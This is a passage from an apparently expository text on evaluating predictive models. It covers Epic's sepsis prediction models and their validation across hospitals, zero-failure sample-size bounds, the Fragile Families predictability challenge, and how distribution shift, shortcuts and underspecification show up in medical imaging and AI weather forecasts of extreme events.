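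Clinical definitions have a similar weakness. Sepsis-3, a definition many researchers use, requires organ dysfunction together with a suspected infection. In applying it, Wong, Currey and colleagues counted an infection as suspected only if someone had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If a patient had sepsis that nobody suspected, the test would count the patient as not having sepsis and a correct alert as a false alarm.

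Dutta and colleagues tested the same scores against three definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.94 under the definition that Medicare uses for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under Sepsis-3 and 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition. Evaluators should write down their definition before testing, because anyone who chose one after seeing the results could report whichever figure they liked.

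They should fix the alert threshold beforehand for the same reason. A hospital committee at Michigan had chosen a threshold of 6 for version 1, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8.

### Discrimination and calibration

Discrimination is how well the scores separate patients who develop sepsis from those who do not. To calculate AUROC, an evaluator pairs every patient who developed sepsis with every patient who did not, and finds the fraction of pairs in which the patient with sepsis had the higher score, counting each tie as half. Suppose two patients with sepsis reached top scores of 9 and 4, and three patients without it reached 6, 3 and 1. The model ordered every pair correctly except 4 and 6. That is five of six pairs, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. At Michigan, the Epic model would have ordered about 63 pairs in 100 correctly, compared with 50 for random guessing.

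AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. It therefore can't show whether a model is well calibrated. If it is, about 20 percent of the patients to whom it assigns a 20 percent risk will develop sepsis. The evaluator checks calibration by grouping patients with similar predicted risks and comparing each group's average prediction with the fraction who developed sepsis.

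Wong, Otles and colleagues found that version 1 was poor at both discrimination and calibration. The scores from version 2 are not probabilities, and Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk. When they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, they found a calibration error of 0.05 for Sepsis-3. Only 2.9 percent of the patients had sepsis, so if calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed risk, a useless model that gave every patient a risk of zero would have a lower error, 0.029.

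Nurses need the score to be well calibrated if they read it as a risk, but if they see only the alerts, they depend on the threshold and on how many alerts are correct.

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

Sensitivity is the fraction of patients with sepsis whom the model flags, and specificity is the fraction of patients without sepsis whom it leaves alone. Neither tells a doctor how likely it is that a flagged patient has sepsis. That is the positive predictive value, which also depends on the prevalence, the fraction of all patients who have the disease:

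predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) gives a sensitivity of 33 percent and a specificity of 83 percent for the 2021 Michigan test. At a prevalence of 7 percent, 70 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis. The model flags 23 of them, along with 17 percent of the other 930, or 158 patients. Since 23 of the 181 flagged patients have sepsis, the predictive value is about 13 percent. The actual counts give 12 percent because the prevalence was closer to 6.6 percent. Staff would have to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

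If Epic's sepsis model kept the sensitivity and specificity it had at Michigan in a hospital where only 2 percent of patients had sepsis, its predictive value, the share of its alerts that are correct, would fall below 4 percent. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a predictive value from one hospital will hold in another. To make half of the alerts correct at Michigan without catching any more cases, Epic would have had to raise the specificity from 83 to more than 97 percent.

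Epic responded that the Michigan researchers had chosen a low threshold in a "hypothetical configuration", according to *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* in Healthcare IT News. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms. But Michigan's own hospital used the lower threshold for its alerts, and at that threshold the model already missed 67 percent of the hospital's sepsis cases. Raising the threshold could only have increased that share, and it could not have changed the AUROC, which does not depend on any particular threshold.

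### Comparing the model with doctors and simple rules

A correct alert is of little use if the patient is already receiving treatment. Wong, Otles and colleagues therefore compared the alerts with the care that patients received. The model flagged 6,971 patients, 843 of whom had sepsis. Only 183 of those 843 had not received antibiotics by three hours after sepsis began. One in every 38 flagged patients therefore had sepsis that doctors had been slow to treat.

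The model also missed 1,709 patients with sepsis. Healthcare Innovation reported in *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* that 60 percent of these patients still received timely antibiotics, so about 680 did not. Altogether, doctors therefore treated roughly 870 patients late, and the model flagged about a fifth of them. It flagged a smaller share of the patients a warning might have helped than of sepsis patients in general.

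An evaluator should also compare the model with a simpler method, such as a short checklist. If the simpler method does as well, the model may not be worth using. *Sepsis Prediction Model for Determining Sepsis vs SIRS, qSOFA, and SOFA* (2023) compared one model's alerts with scores that clinicians can calculate from a few measurements. At its more accurate thresholds, the model was more specific than those scores, but it missed more cases and was much slower than two of them. Clinicians had typically ordered a culture or antibiotics 68 to 145 minutes before the model reached the threshold.

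### Predicting the doctor's suspicion

A model can seem to predict a disease when it is responding to what doctors have already done about it. Doctors order blood cultures and antibiotics when they suspect an infection, and version 1 of the Epic sepsis model used antibiotics as an input. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much this mattered in 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 4.9 percent of which involved sepsis.

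The researchers calculated the AUROC three times, using each patient's highest score up to a different moment each time. When they included every score up to discharge, the AUROC was 0.87. When they included only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, it fell to 0.62, close to the 2021 result. But in 85 percent of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the criteria. When the researchers also removed every score after the first such order, the AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

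With these last restrictions, the model flagged a fifth of the patients with sepsis, and its predictive value was 5 percent. Since 4.9 percent of all the patients had sepsis, a patient flagged at that stage was barely more likely to have it than the average patient. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspects that some of the model's data encodes, "perhaps unintentionally", clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

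This may not be the whole explanation, because the model also has less information early in a hospital stay. Patients with sepsis had a median of 22 clinical orders on record when treatment began, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. To separate the two explanations, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nurses' assessments, demographics and past visits but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUROC fell by 0.15 and the simple model's by 0.09, so much of the decline probably came from the shortage of early information. The rest is consistent with the Epic model's dependence on doctors' actions, and under either explanation the model would not have given a hospital an early warning.

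A model that depends on which tests doctors order may also wrongly reassure them. Prasad and colleagues (2023) point out that some warning algorithms could indicate a low risk simply because nobody ordered the tests. A missing test order is most misleading as a sign of low risk when the doctors have overlooked the disease.

The usual cut-off, when a patient meets the criteria, may also be too late for practical purposes. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose to start seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. Many tests would count an alert two hours before onset as early, but these clinicians would already have been treating the patient for five hours.

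### Results from other hospitals

The Michigan results came from one academic hospital. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies of version 1, with 922,754 patients, and obtained an average AUROC of 0.65. The 95 percent confidence interval was 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below the range Epic had reported. The AUROC varied widely between hospitals, from 0.54 to 0.72 across the nine in one of the studies. The other two studies came from Michigan and covered overlapping periods, so they were not fully independent.

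Patel and colleagues estimated that 99.7 percent of the variation between results reflected real differences between sites and studies rather than chance, so a hospital can't expect to get the average result. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in the nine-hospital study, the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other illnesses in very sick patients.

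Epic responded in a statement to TechTarget, published in *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. A spokesperson said the pooled studies mostly concerned first-generation models, and that hospitals can adapt the current sepsis model to their own patients. Epic said it already advised customers to validate and customize its models locally.

Version 2, a different kind of model that Epic released in 2022, combines many decision trees, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems that had each retrained it this way. At each site, they chose the threshold at which the model caught 60 percent of the sepsis cases in the test.

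| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Threshold | AUROC | AUROC before clinicians acted | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20% |

Version 2 of Epic's sepsis model did better than version 1 at all four sites, and its AUROC fell only slightly when the researchers excluded scores recorded after clinicians had acted. The results agree with the figures of 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. But at least 74 percent of the patients it flagged never developed sepsis. The thresholds varied so much between hospitals that one could not safely use another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 percent of its cases.

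Doctors could see the alerts during this test, so an alert may have prompted a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics. Those orders would have helped the patient qualify as a Sepsis-3 case and made the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues thought this probably had little effect, because sepsis rates did not change after the hospitals introduced version 2, and all four hospitals had previously used version 1 in the same way.

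Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by running the model silently, so that clinicians never saw the scores. They also repeated Kamran's analysis. Under Sepsis-3, removing scores from after the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference, but this is not very informative because they had dated the onset of sepsis from those same orders. Removing scores from after the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis, reduced the AUROC from 0.89 to 0.75. But the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes predictive value across all thresholds, rose from 0.24 to 0.38, so the model's performance before doctors become suspicious looks worse by one measure and better by the other.

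### Repeated scores and small groups

A model that produces a score every 15 minutes makes hundreds of predictions about a patient who stays for a week, and evaluators can count them in different ways. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compares two of these ways, using 31,951 hospitalizations in the Tufts Medicine system, near Boston. It evaluates version 2 of the sepsis model without local retraining.

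They first gave each patient a single score. For patients with sepsis, they used the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else, the highest score of the whole stay. The AUROC was 0.86, and there were about six false alerts for each true one. This method ignores any false alerts that patients with sepsis set off earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis also tended to go home within hours, which gave them few chances to set off an alert.

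The researchers then took each patient's highest recent score at every hour of the stay and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each true one. Wong, Currey and colleagues had also scored predictions separately and found a smaller decline, to between 0.75 and 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. However, their hospitals had retrained the model, and they did not average the results hour by hour. A hospital that wants to know how often its nurses will be interrupted should count alerts. One score per patient may be adequate for deciding which patients to put on a watchlist.

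Evaluators should also report results for separate groups of patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues found no clear sign that version 2 did better or worse for any particular age, sex, race or ethnicity once they adjusted for how common sepsis was in each group. The adjustment helps explain differences between groups, but those differences affect patients whatever their cause. At Tufts, the specificity was 99 percent for patients under 34 and 68 percent for those over 69, so nearly a third of the older patients without sepsis would have set off an alert. More than half of all the sepsis cases were in that older group.

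Small groups can produce nonsensical results. Among 1,397 obstetric admissions in Dutta and colleagues' data, one woman had sepsis under the CDC definition, and the model's AUROC for the group was 0.04. Under Sepsis-3, there was also one case, but the AUROC was 0.80. Both AUROCs had narrow confidence intervals, but neither can be used to predict how the model would rank the next obstetric patient with sepsis.

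### A model that transferred well

A model's performance does not always collapse at a new hospital. Duke Health, in North Carolina, developed a deep learning model called Sepsis Watch for its emergency department. Its developers warned in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (2020) that they had studied it at a single centre and did not know how well it would generalize.

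*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) then tested Sepsis Watch on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, so the model worked about equally well at every site. Some of the model's developers took part in the test, so it was less independent than the Michigan study of Epic's model.

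These figures do not prove that Sepsis Watch is better than version 2 of Epic's model. Emergency departments see many patients who are plainly not septic, and Wong, Currey and colleagues found their highest AUROCs at the sites where most sepsis began in the emergency department. The area under the precision-recall curve for Sepsis Watch was between 0.18 and 0.25, so it too would raise many false alarms at most useful thresholds. A fair comparison would require running both models on the same patients with the same definition of sepsis.

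### How many cases are enough

Sepsis is common enough for a large hospital to collect hundreds of cases in a few months. Some failures are so rare that a direct test may never include one. The wind-farm calculation, which called for 59 days without a failure, works for any failure rate. If a model fails with probability p on each case, independently of the others, an evaluator sets its chance of a perfect record over n cases to 5 percent:

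(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After n cases without a failure, the evaluator can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. For the wind farm, this bound is 3/59, or about 5 percent.

The hospital that wanted at least 499 out of 500 discharge summaries to list every current medication can accept a failure rate of at most 1 in 500. So 3/n must be no more than 0.002, and n must be at least 1,500. A ward that discharges 20 patients a day would produce that many summaries in 75 days, and a nurse or pharmacist would have to check each one against the patient's actual medications.

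If an omission could kill a patient, the hospital might instead want a failure rate below 1 in 100,000. It would then need 300,000 summaries without a failure, which would take the ward 41 years, and the model would no longer be in use by then. Using more wards would shorten the wait, but someone would still have to check all 300,000 summaries. A checker who missed one error per 100,000 summaries could invalidate the result.

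The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent and come from the context of use. If 1,500 summaries concern only 50 patients with nearly the same prescriptions, they provide less evidence than 1,500 independent summaries would. A separate bound applies to each group. If only 30 of the 1,500 summaries a hospital checked were for patients on dialysis, it can be confident only that the failure rate for those patients is below about 10 percent.

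### When the target is hard to predict

A low score may mean that the model is poor, or that nobody could predict the outcome from the available data. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues investigated this in the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The challenge used a long-running study of American children born around 2000. Participating researchers received nearly 13,000 variables on 4,242 families, recorded between the child's birth and age nine. For half of the families, they also received six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. They then predicted these outcomes for families whose results the organizers had withheld.

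The organizers measured success with a version of R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the true outcome for a family, ŷᵢ is the prediction, and ȳ is the average outcome in the training data. A perfect model scores 1, and predicting ȳ for every family scores 0.

One hundred sixty teams submitted predictions, many using complex machine-learning methods. The best R² was about 0.2 for school grades and for material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. The organizers' baseline, a simple regression with four variables, did almost as well. The size of the errors depended much more on the family than on the method, so the teams tended to fail on the same children.

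Ian Lundberg and colleagues, including Salganik, looked for the reasons in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024). They interviewed 40 of the families and combined what they learned with a mathematical division of the error. If x stands for everything the data record about a family and f(x) for the model's prediction, the expected squared error has two parts:

E[(y − f(x))²] = E[(y − E[y|x])²] + E[(f(x) − E[y|x])²]

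E[y|x] is the average outcome among all families with the same recorded data, and it is the best possible prediction from x. The first term on the right, which Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible error, is the error that even this prediction would leave, because families who look identical in the data still turn out differently. An important event may happen after the last survey, or the survey may omit something that matters or record an answer inaccurately. The other term is learning error, the distance between the model and the best possible prediction. More training families or a better algorithm can reduce learning error, but only different data can reduce the first term.

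An evaluator can't calculate the two terms separately, because nobody knows E[y|x]. When 160 teams with different methods all do badly, that suggests most of the error is irreducible, but it doesn't prove it. The teams all trained on the same couple of thousand families, and a much larger sample might have revealed patterns that none of them could find.

The cause of a low score doesn't matter when deciding whether to deploy a model. A model that predicts evictions with an R² of 0.05 is a poor basis for deciding which family to visit, whether or not a better one is possible. The cause does matter for deciding what to do next, because looking for a better algorithm won't help if the data can't support one. When Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions of Epic's sepsis model on the same patients, version 2 ranked them better at all four sites, so at least part of version 1's error there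 was learning error.

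## Testing cases unlike the training data

The hospitals that tested Epic's sepsis models could collect data on thousands of patients like the ones they planned to use the models on. A weather service has no such data for testing whether a model will warn of a storm stronger than any on record. A company selling a diagnostic model to hospitals it has never worked with has a similar problem. Both have to test their models on other cases and infer how well they will do on the new ones.

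### What a held-out score guarantees

Suppose every example, an input with its outcome, is drawn at random from a probability distribution P. Grote, Genin and Sullivan's *Reliability in Machine Learning* defines a model's accuracy as the probability that it gives the correct outcome for a new draw from P. The share of test examples the model gets right is an unbiased estimate of that probability, provided nobody used those examples to choose the model. If it gets 90 percent of 10,000 independent examples right, its accuracy on further draws from P is probably within about 0.6 percentage points of 90 percent.

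All of this reasoning is about P. If a hospital's patients come from a different distribution, the guarantee no longer applies, and a larger test set from P does nothing to restore it. A difference between the cases a model was trained on and those it meets in use is a distribution shift. The probability of meeting a particular input and outcome together can be written in two ways, which help to separate three kinds of shift:

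P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y|x) = P(y) × P(x|y)

In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs P(x) changes, but P(y|x), the chance of each outcome for a given input, does not. A hospital that opens a ward for the elderly will see more ninety-year-olds, but a ninety-year-old with certain signs is as likely to have sepsis as before. The shift does no harm if the model is accurate at every age. But if the training data contained few ninety-year-olds, the model may be inaccurate for them, because errors on their cases had little effect on the fit. An evaluator can detect a covariate shift without knowing any outcomes, for example by comparing the ages of current patients with those in the training data.

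In a label shift, P(y) changes. The disease becomes more or less common, but sick patients look the same as before, and so do healthy ones. Sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but predictive value and calibration change. A hospital that knows the new prevalence can correct for this. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives a patient a 20 percent risk, or odds of 0.25, at a hospital where 7 percent of patients have the disease. At a hospital where only 2 percent have it, the overall odds of disease are 0.020 instead of 0.075, so the patient's odds fall by the same factor, to 0.068, or a risk of about 6 percent.

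In a concept shift, P(y|x) itself changes, so the same input no longer predicts the same outcome. Grote and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, where many early symptoms lost their predictive value as the virus mutated. Inputs alone can't reveal a concept shift, so someone has to collect outcomes in the new setting. A move from one hospital to another often involves all three kinds of shift at once.

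### Shortcuts

Doctors at a hypothetical hospital send the patients they are most worried about to a particular scanner, which prints a small mark on each image. The mark agrees with the final diagnosis in 95 percent of cases. At other hospitals, the choice of scanner is unrelated to illness, and the mark agrees in 50 percent of cases. A real clinical sign, such as a shadow on the lung, agrees with the diagnosis in 85 percent of cases at every hospital.

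In 1,000 held-out cases from the first hospital, a model that follows the mark will be right about 950 times, and a model that follows the shadow about 850 times. A developer who goes by the score will choose the model that follows the mark. Giving the model both inputs doesn't change this. Suppose half the patients are ill and the two inputs err independently. The mark is right and the shadow wrong with probability 0.95 × 0.15, or about 14 percent, and the reverse happens with probability 0.05 × 0.85, or about 4 percent. The most accurate rule therefore follows the mark whenever the two disagree, so the shadow never changes the answer.

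At the other hospitals, this model will be right in 500 cases out of 1,000, whereas a model that used the shadow would be right in 850. If a fraction q of future patients come from the first hospital, the model that uses the mark will be right with probability 0.95q + 0.5(1 − q), which is above 0.85 only when q is more than 78 percent. Testing more patients from the first hospital would only make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

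A shortcut is a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not in the target as a whole. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a neural network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink surgeons had drawn around lesions that doctors already thought were cancerous. If a clinic used the network to help make that judgement, the lesions would not yet be marked.

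### Underspecification

Suppose the mark also agrees with the diagnosis in only 85 percent of cases at the first hospital. A held-out test can then no longer distinguish a model that follows the mark from one that follows the shadow. Which of the two models training produces may depend on chance, such as the parameters' random starting values. D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, use the term underspecification for this situation, in which many different models fit the training and test data equally well and nothing in the procedure selects the one that will work elsewhere.

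Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, the number of infected people I changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(S/N)I − I/D

where S is the number of people still susceptible, N is the whole population, β is the rate of transmission and D is how many days a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. The early data determine only this difference. For instance, β = 1.3 with D = 1 and β = 0.35 with D = 20 both give a growth rate of 0.3 a day, so both fit the first weeks equally well. But in the first case, infections peak at about 3 percent of the population, and in the second at about 58 percent. More early data would not settle which is right, but a study of how long patients stay infectious would.

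D'Amour and colleagues also used real data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to build 1,000 models that predict the pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants are so closely correlated that a model needs only one from each cluster, and the researchers varied which one each model used. All the models did about equally well on held-out British participants, but their errors varied far more from model to model on participants whom the researchers classed as non-British. The models' ranks on the two tests were only weakly correlated (0.135), so a developer could not have used the British test to pick a model that would do well on the non-British group.

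D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 deep neural networks to classify images, using the same data and settings and varying only the random seed, which sets things like the starting parameters. Accuracy on the ordinary test was 75.9 percent, give or take about 0.1 percentage points, but the classifiers differed in how well they handled altered images. The team found similar differences in medical imaging, language processing and predictions from patient records.

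Retraining a model several times with small changes can help an evaluator tell the two problems apart. If a shortcut scores best on the training data, as in the 95 percent example, every retrained model should learn it and fail in the same way. If different models fit the data equally well, the retrained models may fail in different ways. Agreement among them doesn't rule out this second problem, because small changes to the training may produce only a few of the models that fit.

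Later experiments have often included such retraining, and random differences between training runs do not always matter much. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, trained five networks with different seeds to detect breast cancer metastases in lymph node images from a Dutch hospital. On held-out slides from that hospital, the average AUROC was 0.98. On 34,904 images from another Dutch hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently, the average was 0.94, with a standard deviation between networks of only 0.01. However, the images came from just ten slides per hospital, so they cover far less variety than the same number of images from separate slides would.

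### New places, new dates and altered inputs

Testing at a new site, as Pizzochero and Ratti did, is often the most practical check, but it assumes that the new site differs from the training site in the ways that future sites will. To measure how unfamiliar the second hospital's images were, Pizzochero and Ratti compared the 512 numbers that a network computes from each image just before it produces its output. For each image, they averaged the distances to the nearest training images and scaled the result so that 0 means identical and 1 means as different as possible.

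The median distance to the ten nearest training images was 0.11 for images that the network classified correctly and 0.19 for images that it got wrong. The network's confidence also fell with distance. But the correctly classified images from the second hospital were hardly further from the training images than the correctly classified held-out images from the first. By this measure, most of the second hospital's images were similar to the training data, so the good result is little evidence of how well the network would do at a hospital whose slides look different.

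This measure can miss differences that matter for the diagnosis. If the network ignores some feature, two images that differ only in that feature will get nearly the same 512 numbers and look close together.

Testing on cases from a later period has a similar weakness, because new cases may closely resemble old ones. Pizzochero and Ratti tested ESM-2, a model of protein sequences trained on data from 2021 or earlier, on 300 proteins that entered a public database in 2026. They hid 15 percent of each sequence and had the model fill in the gaps. The proteins on which it succeeded had a median distance of only 0.17 from a sample of older ones. Most new entries in such databases are related to old ones, so being five years newer did not make these proteins very unfamiliar.

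An evaluator can also change one thing in an input and see whether the output changes as it should. In the scanner example, they could erase the mark from some images and add it to others. If the diagnosis changes, the model has learned the shortcut. For a program that predicts how a drug attaches to a protein, they could replace the amino acids at the attachment site with ones that leave no room for the drug. If the program still places the drug there, it has probably relied on the protein's resemblance to known examples rather than on the forces between atoms.

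These tests work only if the evaluator knows how the correct answer should change and the altered input is otherwise realistic. They also cover only the changes that someone thinks of. D'Amour and colleagues showed mathematically, for a simple kind of neural network, that a small shift in the inputs can triple one trained network's error while barely affecting another that did equally well on the ordinary test. The harmful shift depends on the random choices made in training each network, so testing one could fail to reveal the shift that harms the other.

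### Removing the strongest storms

Researchers can remove the strongest known storms from a weather model's training data and then test the model on storms of that strength, since they can't test it on a storm that has never happened. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* with FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather. They trained it on data from 1979 to 2015 in ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

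The lower the air pressure at a tropical cyclone's centre, the stronger the cyclone. Sun and colleagues removed every training sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which roughly means every sample with a storm of Category 3 or above. Losing this quarter of the data could itself worsen the results, so they made a control set by removing a quarter of the samples at random while keeping all the strong storms. They also made two sets that each lacked strong storms in only one ocean basin. They trained five networks on each set and tested them on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

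| Training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Everything | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter removed, strong storms kept | About as good |
| All strong tropical cyclones removed | Much too weak |
| Strong cyclones removed from the North Atlantic or the Western Pacific | In that basin, much better than with all of them removed, but worse than with everything |

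The networks trained without strong cyclones rarely forecast a pressure below 980 hectopascals, although a Category 5 storm in these data falls below 970. Given a storm that was already very strong as a starting point, they forecast that it would weaken. Nothing in the output indicated that the forecast was unreliable. But they forecast ordinary global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of strong cyclones as well as the other networks did. An evaluator who relied on the global score would have had no reason to prefer one network to another.

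The results for single basins are more encouraging. The networks trained without strong storms in the Western Pacific forecast that all 13 strong storms tested there would intensify. For 3 of those storms, they did about as well as the networks trained on the full data. They had apparently learned from strong storms in other oceans, which form in the same way.

All the training sets also contained deep low-pressure systems from outside the tropics, with central pressures as low as those of the missing cyclones, but these did not help. Mid-latitude storms draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, whereas tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing water vapour, and pressure and wind are related differently in the two. Transfer seems to have depended more on whether the storms worked in the same way than on whether their pressures were in the same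 range.

Sun and colleagues also checked the forecasts against a law of physics. Above the layer of air nearest the ground, the winds circling a cyclone should approximately satisfy

g ∂Z/∂r = V²/r + fV

where Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, r is the distance from the centre, V is the wind speed, g is gravity and f reflects the Earth's rotation. The left side is the inward pull of the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward effect of the circling motion and the Earth's spin. An evaluator can check this balance for any storm, including one that has never occurred, because no recorded outcome is needed.

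Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the balance failed in forecasts from the networks trained without strong cyclones and from those trained on everything, which forecast Category 5 storms fairly well. This failure would matter to someone studying the structure of cyclones, but it did not distinguish the networks that could forecast a storm's strength from those that could not. A forecast that kept the balance could also be wrong, for example if it predicted a weak storm when the real one was strong.

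### Record heat

FourCastNet is an early model, and researchers disagree about how well its successors handle extremes. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi) with HRES, the high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which computes the weather from physical equations. They counted a temperature as a heat record if it exceeded every ERA5 temperature for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017.

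Across 2020, the AI models were mostly more accurate than HRES, but HRES was more accurate on that year's records (162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind) at almost every lead time. There were far fewer independent events than records, because one heatwave can break records in many neighbouring places. The AI models tended to make mistakes on the same events, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as if their forecasts had a soft ceiling near the most extreme training value. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have trouble extrapolating.

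Wessel, Spuler and colleagues think much of this gap comes from how the models were compared (*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, 2026). The three AI models each give a single forecast. Developers often train models of this kind to minimize squared error, which rewards forecasting the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 34 or 40 degrees and the record is 38. The best forecast by squared error is 37, so a model trained this way would not forecast a record even if it had the odds exactly right. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can forecast 40.

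Wessel and colleagues support this with the European Centre's ensemble, a set of 50 physical simulations with slightly different starting conditions. On days with record heat, the ensemble's average also had much larger errors than HRES, although both rely on the same physics. Evidence from Zhang and colleagues' study also supports it. One version of GraphCast had received further training on data from 2016 to 2021, which included the test year of 2020, and it still did worse than HRES on that year's records. A lack of similar training examples therefore can't fully explain why it did worse.

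Averaging doesn't explain everything either. Zhang and colleagues also compared GraphCast and HRES on cases where both models had forecast a record, whether or not one occurred. A forecast of the true average should have the smallest expected squared error on any cases selected in advance, but HRES was still more accurate. These cases were far fewer, but they suggest that GraphCast's forecasts of extremes had a real fault.

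For a fairer comparison, Wessel and colleagues used newer AI models that produce many possible forecasts, as the physical ensemble does. In 2022, between 39 and 45 percent of heat records, depending on the lead time, were hotter than all 50 physical simulations. The figure for WeatherNext2, one of the AI models, was 9 to 17 percent. Much of this difference arose because the physical simulations were too similar to one another. After a standard statistical correction, the physical ensemble's figure fell to between 9 and 16 percent. WeatherNext2 still gave better probabilities of record heat, as measured by the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Three days ahead, WeatherNext2's score was 24 percent better than the uncorrected ensemble's, while the corrected ensemble's was 14 percent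 better.

The result also depends on which data are treated as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues mainly used the European Centre's own analysis of the weather at the start of each forecast, which contained 795,818 record temperatures for 2022. ERA5 contained 622,799, and only 317,268 appeared in both. When they used ERA5 as the truth, the AI models beat the physical ensemble on some measures and lost on others. When compared with readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, but by a smaller margin. About 51 percent of station records exceeded every WeatherNext2 or WeatherGen forecast, compared with about 62 percent for the physical ensemble.

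Someone choosing a system to warn of heatwaves now has good evidence for the newer AI models, though from only one year. The same evidence gives weaker support for their ability to extrapolate. Wessel and colleagues also defined records relative to 1979 to 2017, so a model trained on later data may already have been trained on examples of comparable heat. They say their results do not rule out limits on extrapolation.

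The newer models forecast a tropical cyclone's position better than its intensity. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that FGN (also called WeatherNext2) forecast position better than the physical ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025, but still tended to underestimate the strongest winds. The developers of WeatherNext Cyclones, a more specialized model, added a database of historical cyclones to the training data. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, they report that its forecasts of track, intensity and size for storms from 2023 to 2025 were, on average, as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later. Better training data may therefore correct the underestimated winds, but this result does not show that the model could forecast a storm stronger than any in the database.

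In at least one case, a learned model did go beyond the local record. Zhang and colleagues note that GraphCast accurately forecast Dubai's unprecedented rain in 2024. It may have succeeded because similar storms had occurred in other regions. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* takes its title from this idea, that a model can apply what it has learned about one place to another. Like the transfer between ocean basins, this is extrapolation to a new place but not necessarily to a new kind or strength of event.

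### What an indirect test supports

When a model passes an indirect test, an evaluator should ask how likely an inadequate model would be to pass it too. Suppose the evaluator thinks the model has a 50 percent chance of being adequate and that 90 percent of adequate models would pass the test. If 80 percent of inadequate models would also pass, a pass raises the probability of adequacy to only 53 percent. If just 10 percent of inadequate models would pass, it raises the probability to 90 percent.

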